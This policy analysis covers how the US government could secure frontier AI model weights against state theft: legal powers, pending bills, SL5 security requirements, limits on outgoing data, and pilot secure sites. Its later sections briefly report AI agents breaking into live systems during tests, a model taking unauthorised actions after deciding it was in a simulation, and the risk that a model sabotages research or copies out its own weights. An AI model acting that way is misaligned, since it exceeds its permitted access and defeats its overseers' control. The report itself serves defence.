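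In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That is small compared with what the largest companies earn from other customers. Anthropic has shown that a leading developer will give up its military business over a disagreement, and a company that thinks security will make it lose the lead in AI might do the same.

A facility clearance allows a company to handle classified information. An agency has to sponsor the company, its top managers need personal clearances, and inspectors check whether foreign owners could influence the company. The process usually takes months. A clearance would bring government supervision, but only over the rooms and computers used for classified work. The company could keep a well-guarded copy of its model there and leave the original on its ordinary research network.

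The government can't classify the weights of an AI model that a company built with its own money. The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Nuclear weapons data are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret no matter who produces them. Congress could pass a similar law for AI.

The government controls other things that AI companies want. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed to the White House that AI companies should get privileged access to the electricity grid only if they had verifiable protection against foreign theft. This condition could influence companies more than a $200 million contract, because electricity limits how fast they can expand. It would mainly affect data centres that don't have power connections yet, whereas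 a company whose model had just been stolen would be keeping its next one in a data centre that was already running.

### Which arrangement would produce the best security

RAND's comparison of governance models suggests that the measures a government could adopt quickly are weak. Mitch and colleagues describe three systems for enforcing security standards at AI companies and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

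| Approach | What it would rest on | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law and a new institute in the Commerce Department | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the government | White House budget office policy and procurement rules | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | An agreement among companies | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
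| Self-regulation with government help | Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

Only the first approach is meant to protect every high-risk developer from attacks by states. Under it, government testers would try to break into the companies, inspectors would visit them, and the institute could suspend the operations of a company that kept failing. The requirements in the other approaches have to stay moderate, because a company that finds them too strict can leave.

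These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on interviews and seven existing systems in other industries, and they apply to normal times. Just after a theft, a frightened company might accept much more under a voluntary arrangement than RAND expects, at least for a few months. Self-regulation would still leave gaps at companies that hadn't been robbed, and the thief could target one of them next.

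*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, 30 November 2026) addresses its eight proposals to the president rather than Congress. It argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A president who agreed could offer help, send export letters, demand information and rewrite contracts on his own authority. To hold every developer to the same enforceable standard, including those that refused federal contracts and employed only Americans, he would still need Congress to enact something like RAND's first approach.

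### New legislation

The American AI Security Act would make government reviews of powerful models mandatory but would do little against theft. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 18 September 2026 and introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. House leaders sent it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

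Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to let the NSA examine a covered model before its first release or after a major change. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline.

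The review happens only before release, and a spy may already have copied the model by then. The NSA could conceivably recommend better protection for the weights, but the review is about what a model can do.

Other bills deal with different parts of the problem:

- The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
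- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that it considered too dangerous (Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) saw the text before the bill's introduction).
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would oblige developers of designated models to tell the Commerce Department about a theft of weights within seven days of discovering it, as Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports. It would close the gap that lets a company keep quiet.
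- The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years and have it write voluntary security guidelines, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The two shutdown powers would be more useful after a theft than they look, because a government that could halt training of the next model until the company had secured it would have leverage it now lacks. But the commerce secretary would have to argue that weak security amounted to an imminent catastrophe, and the company would surely contest that.

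Congress has moved slowly so far. The Great American AI Act's sponsors published their draft on 4 June and later split it into 11 bills to avoid sending one bill to as many as eight committees. That summer, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the sponsors, called it "a frustratingly slow process".

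A theft could make Congress legislate much faster. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app took 50 days from introduction to signature in 2024, even though it responded only to fears about how China might use data. But enforcement also depends on the president. The TikTok law gave the owner another 270 days to comply, and when they ran out in January 2025, Trump declined to enforce it. The sale took another year.

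The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks protecting weights from China is one of the few AI measures that might attract such majorities, and suggests that Congress could require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Congress could attach this requirement to a defence or spending bill that the president could hardly refuse to sign.

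### A data centre the government owns

The government could offer to house the next model itself, and some of the groundwork exists. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that an executive order of January 2025 had made federal sites available for AI data centres (CNAS, 2025). Trump later replaced that order with his own but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including the nuclear complexes at Oak Ridge and Savannah River. These sites already have guards and fences, but the data centres would be private, and the companies would bring their own networks and staff.

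The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* proposed starting construction faster by using a law that lets the defence secretary build military facilities in a national emergency without Congress approving each project. The law applies only to an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, and the buildings must support that use. Trump relied on it for his border wall in 2019, and a federal appeals court ruled against him. Congress then limited spending under the law to $100 million per emergency when all the construction is in the United States. A large AI data centre costs billions, so $100 million might pay for one secure building but not for the computers inside it.

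Congress could pay for a secure data centre, and a company might gladly accept it. The company could still decline to put its best model there.

### Taking over a company or a project

A US president cannot seize an AI company by executive order alone. President Truman tried this with the steel mills in 1952, when a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court stopped him within two months, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not given him the power. The Defense Production Act originally allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

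The law on military conscription still gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. Lawyers could spend months arguing over whether a model that millions of civilians use fits that description. Even if the government won, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation, which could mean hundreds of billions of dollars for the largest AI developers. The government also couldn't compel the researchers to stay, and the takeover would not by itself improve the company's security.

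A partial takeover by agreement is more plausible. In 2025 the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in return for grants, most of which it had already promised. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that gives the president a veto over certain decisions. An AI company that needed federal money to rebuild its security might accept a government veto over its security budget or its choice of security chief. The two sides could reach such a deal within weeks if both wanted it.

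In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the government's control over AI to grow, because states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force. He describes the process as a series of "mad executive scrambles" that officials often half reverse, usually leaving something in place. If he is right, the months after a theft would probably bring several overlapping and partly inconsistent orders rather than one nationalisation.

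### Six months after a secret finding

Suppose that on day 0 the NSA concludes, in a classified report, that Chinese intelligence has copied the weights of an American company's best model. The president wants the company to reach SL5 and wants to keep the theft secret. The Defense Production Act is in force. The measures the government could lawfully put in place depend mostly on whether the company cooperates.

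| | If the company cooperates | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | Signed consent for FBI and NSA threat-hunting; temporary access to the intelligence for a few executives; limits on outgoing traffic | An export letter restricting foreign access to the weights; no duty to improve security |
| Day 30 | A written security agreement with deadlines; the first rated orders for equipment | Security conditions on licences for foreign employees; a compulsory demand for information; probably a lawsuit |
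| Day 90 | The same terms in a federal contract; government-funded equipment on order | Answers to the demand for information; possibly an export rule for all developers of advanced models |
| Day 180 | Regular inspections; a facility clearance for part of the company | The same licence conditions, if the courts have allowed them; a new law only if the theft has become public |

By day 7 the cooperative company would be doing more than the government could force the other company to do in six months. Its promises would become enforceable only when it signed a contract, which could happen by day 30 if the Defense Department used an "other transaction" agreement and by day 90 under more ordinary procedures. The 30-day notice to Congress for larger title III purchases would be over by then, or the president could have waived it.

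A government that wanted to keep the theft secret would have fewer options. Export letters and demands for information can stay private unless someone leaks them. Sanctions have to be public because banks need to know whose assets to freeze, so the president could not impose them without revealing the theft. An export rule for the whole industry would also be public, but the Commerce Department could issue it without mentioning the theft.

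The refusing company would probably ask a court to suspend the licence conditions within days of receiving them. Its best argument would be that Congress passed the 2018 act to control transfers of technology to foreigners, not how an American company guards a building in San Francisco. The government would answer that a poorly guarded model is likely to be stolen and end up abroad, which would have the same effect as exporting it. Judges usually defer to the president on national security, but they would have no close precedent. The government would also have to decide how much of the NSA's evidence to show them at a hearing.

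If the theft became public on day 60 and Congress then acted as fast as it did on TikTok, a law could be in force by day 110. A compliance period as long as TikTok's would run until day 380. Congress could shorten that period to a month, but the company would still have to do the work needed to comply.

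## How long it takes to build the highest level of security

How long a company takes to reach SL5, the highest security level, depends first on how secure it already is. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or below SL3 in December 2026, at least two levels short of SL5.

### Where the companies stand

Outside estimates have changed little since early 2025. In April of that year Dean placed both companies at WSL2, largely because he assumed that about 1,000 employees could work with the weights. He thought Google might have reached WSL3. In *After Mythos* (2026), Rosen and Covino judged that most frontier companies were vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. That would put them below SL3, which should stop crime syndicates. But Rosen was also one of the Financial Times' sources, so the two judgements aren't fully independent.

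The companies' statements describe their plans more than their current security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the theft and sabotage of its models among the areas where it must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness. Other companies had promised less a year earlier. Sella Nevo, who had led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, pointed out in the 2025 proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for comparably dangerous models.

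Anthropic tightened its security after several incidents in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests, because another firm had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and announced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) also lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation for models under test and stricter controls on training. OpenAI had announced its own plans a week earlier, after its agents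 attacked Hugging Face.

These changes respond to models escaping rather than being stolen, but many of the same defences, such as isolation and close monitoring, hinder both. The 150 engineers may matter most, because a company that has to tighten security quickly will need people who already know its systems.

A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office is more critical. It notes that the company took about three months to notice the earliest incident, which happened in April. Anthropic began checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the letter says there is no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the problem. However, the incidents happened during tests in another firm's environment, and Anthropic may monitor the servers that hold its weights much more closely.

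### What SL5 adds

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most detailed public description of what a company would have to build. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026 and updated it in June. Its 43 requirements, grouped into ten families, cover only what companies must plan years ahead. A company would also have to meet most of the rules in existing high-security standards, including those the Pentagon sets for cloud systems that hold secret data.

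The company would develop, train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would be kept on that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building. An enclave would run only software that the company had tested and cryptographically signed, and hardware at its boundary would limit how much data could leave.

The building rules come largely from those for the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals. The rules forbid windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through two interlocking doors. The racks that hold the weights get a second layer of shielding, because a computer's electromagnetic emissions can reveal what it is processing.

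AI companies can't copy most of this from ordinary data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that current standards rarely recommend enough protection against such emissions outside classified sites. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started to examine AI data centres, but its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is still a draft and offers only basic recommendations.

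The chips that run the model would have to protect it even from their host computer. Data would arrive encrypted, the chip would decrypt it internally, and the host could not read the chip's memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement. Their memory protection depends on the host's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim that this protection withstands physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues warn that designers must include these features before a chip's final design goes to the factory, so a company can't add them to chips it already owns.

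**Software.** Leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code, according to Nevo, and any line may contain a flaw. He wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop tools that automatically rewrite insecure programs and tools that mathematically prove a program does only what it should. Running very little software near the weights is a simpler way to reduce the risk.

**Staff.** The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and people in the top two levels also go through interviews. Only top-level staff may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. A private company can't search government intelligence files, so Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough. They also haven't settled how to vet foreign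 citizens, or how closely companies may monitor staff under California and Illinois law.

To secure their supply chains, companies would track their suppliers, X-ray critical parts and test samples of each batch of chips. All data sent between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. Companies would also screen all incoming training data for hidden attacks, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated opponent. That part of SL5 needs a scientific breakthrough, so a government can't plan when it will be finished.

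Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' login details. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. A company that failed a test would have to wait three months for the next one to show that it had fixed the problem.

### Why the estimates run to years

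The draft lists buildings, hardware and the development of an organisation's own capabilities among the things companies must plan years in advance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about protecting secrets: specialised construction, accreditation and coordination with the government can take years, and vetted staff and separate suppliers need sustained investment well before a company depends on them.

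Nevo wrote in 2025 that if national security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states the next day, the United States would be "years away" from being able to do it. He described a sprint of two or three years to get the security tools ready, with the White House coordinating the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several other departments. Companies would not have to use all of the tools immediately.

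The SL5 Task Force's schedule has the same two steps. The task force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then to need no more than six months to activate it. A company that had the option at the start of 2028 could reach SL5 about 19 months after December 2026, while one that had to wait until the end of 2029 would need about 43 months.

Both figures assume that preparation stays on schedule without the money and urgency that a theft would bring. After a theft, an alarmed government could pay for overtime, waive building permits and give AI companies priority for equipment. But even 19 months is longer than Dean's 12-month forecast, which assumes far more help from AI.

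### Which measures come first

The draft gives no duration for most individual measures, so the order below is an estimate based on what each one involves.

| Time needed | Measures | What a thief could still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Remove most people's access to the weights; delete spare copies; cap outgoing data | Spies who keep their access; algorithmic secrets; slow theft |
| Months | Isolated systems that run only approved software; two-person approval; a first round of vetting | Ordinary buildings and chips; equipment with hidden back doors |
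| Years | Shielded buildings; chips with built-in protection; separate suppliers; enough thoroughly vetted staff | Flaws that nobody has found; hidden attacks in training data |

A company can cut the number of people with access to the model weights in an afternoon, and this may improve security more than any other step it takes that week. Dean assumed that foreign states might have compromised up to 1 per cent of the employees with access to the most valuable secrets. If the same share applied to people with access to the weights, and each were an independent risk, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one spy, while a group of 50 would have about a 40 per cent chance of including one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The 1 per cent is a guess based partly on the Manhattan Project, but a shorter list is much safer at any plausible rate.

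Deleting spare copies takes longer if the company doesn't know where they all are. In May 2025 Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to stop this.

Two-person approval means nobody can move or change the weights alone. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the NSA introduced such a rule for sensitive data and risky tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks. A company can announce the rule in a day, but building it into every system that handles the weights takes months, and the rule is useless if the company overlooks any way around it. Vetting staff takes months, sometimes years, because investigators have to find and interview people.

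The slowest items, the building and the chips, determine the finishing date, so a company that wants SL5 has to order them on the first day. If it finishes the quick measures first, it adds the weeks they take to the total. A government that sees only the quick measures might also think the work is going well when the building doesn't yet have a site.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

Limiting outgoing data is the quick measure whose effect is easiest to calculate. Each byte contains eight bits, so the time a thief needs to copy a file is

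**time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second**

A 10-terabyte model contains 80 trillion bits. A thief would have to send about 15 megabits per second to copy it in two months (about 5.3 million seconds). That is slower than many home internet connections. If the company limits all outgoing traffic to 1.3 megabits per second, the same theft takes almost two years, even if the thief uses all of that capacity.

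The delay also gives defenders longer to notice. Assuming Mandiant's median of 122 days to discovery and a constant daily chance of being caught, about 71 per cent of thieves would stay hidden for two months, but fewer than 2 per cent for two years. But if a third of intrusions are never discovered, roughly a third of thieves would finish even under the lower limit, although the stolen model would be two years old by then.

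A company can enforce the limit in hardware, using a device that can't send more than 1.3 megabits per second. This would slow a theft even if nobody detected it. Monitoring is difficult at the speeds data moves in an AI data centre, and FAI warns that methods of detecting intruders in ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume.

How long the theft takes depends on the size of the file and the number of places a thief can take it from. If the thief can compress the model to one terabyte, sending it takes only about ten weeks at the lower limit. If the company keeps copies at five sites, each with its own connection, the thief can take a different fifth from each and finish in less than five months. The company therefore has to set one combined limit for all its sites, which is easier if it deletes spare copies.

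A low limit leaves enough bandwidth for researchers but not for customers. At roughly four bytes per token, 1.3 megabits per second carries about 3.5 billion tokens a day. Two thousand researchers could each receive about 1.75 million, far more than anyone can read. Ten million customers would get about 350 tokens each, or one short answer a day. The company could therefore use a protected model for its own research but could hardly sell it to the public. Thiergart asked in her 2025 talk whether companies could keep running models for users at all under SL5. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to prevent someone from extracting the weights of an AI system connected to the internet.

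The limit also makes it harder to train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Under the draft standard, enclaves can't connect directly to one another, and any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of sites exchanging updates by disk once a day, but they accept that this rule may make training across several sites impossible. The disks also need guarding, since a single large hard drive can hold a 10-terabyte model.

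### Why it does nothing for secrets

A kilobyte of algorithmic secrets (8,000 bits) would leave the building in about six thousandths of a second at 1.3 megabits per second. To make the transfer take two months, the company would have to limit the connection to one bit every 11 minutes, which would make it unusable.

Protecting secrets therefore means controlling what people know and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, so that no one person can reveal everything. At level 4, a company would give different people slightly different false information to search for leaks, and would make staff take holidays so that colleagues might notice anything odd while they were away. At level 5, nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff could not work on secrets from home, the company would restrict their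 travel, and some might live on site.

These rules are harder to introduce than a data limit because AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas. A company would have to reorganise its research before it could separate its researchers. It would also have to decide what to do about employees who already know its secrets, since no new rule can make them forget. Some of those secrets lose their value as methods improve, but the company can't count on that for its most important ideas.

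### What security costs in research and staff

Nevo thinks SL5 for weights would put only small groups of people under the strictest rules. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of the best model. Most researchers could send questions to the model and receive its answers without being able to copy the weights.

The rules would be a serious nuisance for people working inside an enclave. Researchers could not write and run code interactively there, because all code must first be tested and signed. If a researcher now tries ten small changes a day, and each had to wait a day for approval, the same ten would take two working weeks unless she could submit them together. The draft standard reduces these delays by letting researchers run less sensitive experiments under looser rules elsewhere on the isolated network.

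Investigating a possible intrusion would also be expensive. FAI points out that a company loses computing time whenever it shuts down machines to contain an attack. An executive whose training run is a week from finishing will be tempted to let it finish before investigating.

Staffing may be a harder problem than procedures. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies were not US citizens, including some the companies might not be able to replace. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top researchers originally come from China. If a rule admitted only Americans with full security clearances, a company could lose some of its best people. Thiergart also thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, and she wanted a new vetting system that could admit trustworthy foreigners.

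Researchers might also quit. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, said that top engineers would rather join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. Anyone who left would take secrets with them. A company could reduce this risk by putting isolated offices in San Francisco, which the draft standard allows, but it would have to build them to the same standard as the data centre.

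The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed on the need for strong security and on its cost, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. They were also divided on physical measures such as shielding against emissions. Most intelligence specialists thought these were essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. A government in a hurry would have to settle that dispute early, because shielding affects the design of the building.

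Nobody seems to have measured how much SL5 would slow an AI company down. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a slowdown of up to 13 per cent was worth accepting to protect a four-month lead. Limits on data, access and copies would probably stay within that, but strict compartments for all secret research could easily exceed it. A government therefore has a reason to secure the weights first and accept weaker protection for secrets, at least until the model itself does more of the research.

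### Whether AI labour could shorten the work

AI could speed up the software work considerably. Models that have found thousands of flaws in other people's programs can also search the company's own code, rewrite old programs, draft security rules and check logs for unusual behaviour. Concrete would still take as long to set, finished chips couldn't be given new protections, and background investigators would still have to wait to interview people such as former neighbours.

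The saving depends on how much of the schedule AI can speed up:

**new time = old time × (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up)**

If the work would take 12 months without AI, and 40 per cent of that time goes on tasks that AI can do ten times faster, AI would cut the total to about 7.7 months. Even if AI did those tasks instantly, the rest would take 7.2 months. If the new building takes the longest and the software work happens alongside it, faster software work doesn't change the finishing date.

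The company would also have to trust the AI with its defences. Thiergart and colleagues count a misbehaving model as a new kind of insider threat, because it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. The summer's incidents make this a practical worry. According to the letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. People would therefore need to review the AI's changes to anything that protects the weights, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

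Attackers also have AI, and Nevo expects them to benefit sooner because they can use a new tool immediately, while defenders have to test it and get approval. AI might therefore help a company finish hardening its security earlier but still leave it with a smaller lead over attackers than one would expect from the schedule.

### One model in a small secure site

A government that can't wait years for a company to become secure might secure one model instead. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department build small pilot data centres that can run a finished model but not train one from scratch. The centres would be used to test security methods and handle sensitive work for the government. In an "emergency", they could also house a model whose developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous to leave in an ordinary data centre. Rosen and Covino recommend a similar pilot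 to test cost and feasibility.

The computers would fit in a small space. If each chip has 190 gigabytes of memory, about 53 chips can hold a 10-terabyte model. Serving hundreds of researchers would take many more chips, but still far fewer than training the model. A small site also needs fewer vetted staff and has less equipment to inspect. The site would probably have to use today's chips and rely on guards and locked rooms to make up for their weaknesses, so it might not meet every requirement in the draft standard.

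No small site of this kind appears to have been publicly tested against attackers as capable as those SL5 is meant to stop. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He wants officials to find out which government and commercial buildings they could convert. Converting a building should be quicker than starting from nothing. Moving a model to a site that was ready before a theft could take days. If work began after the theft, even a conversion would probably take many months, because it would still involve shielding the rooms and installing and testing the equipment.

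The site protects a model only if no other copy is easier to steal. A company that moved its best model there but kept selling access to it from ordinary data centres would gain very little. It would also have to take the model off the market and delete the other copies, and the government might have to compensate it for the lost sales. The company might accept this for a model that it uses mainly for its own research or considers too dangerous to sell.

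The next model is harder to protect this way because it spends its first months in a training centre much too large for a pilot site. A thief who is already inside can copy it before anyone moves it. Nevo proposes a full-scale secure data centre, which the government would own and run with private partners at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Until that exists, the company would have to train the model in an ordinary data centre, with a short access list, few copies and a tight limit on outgoing data.
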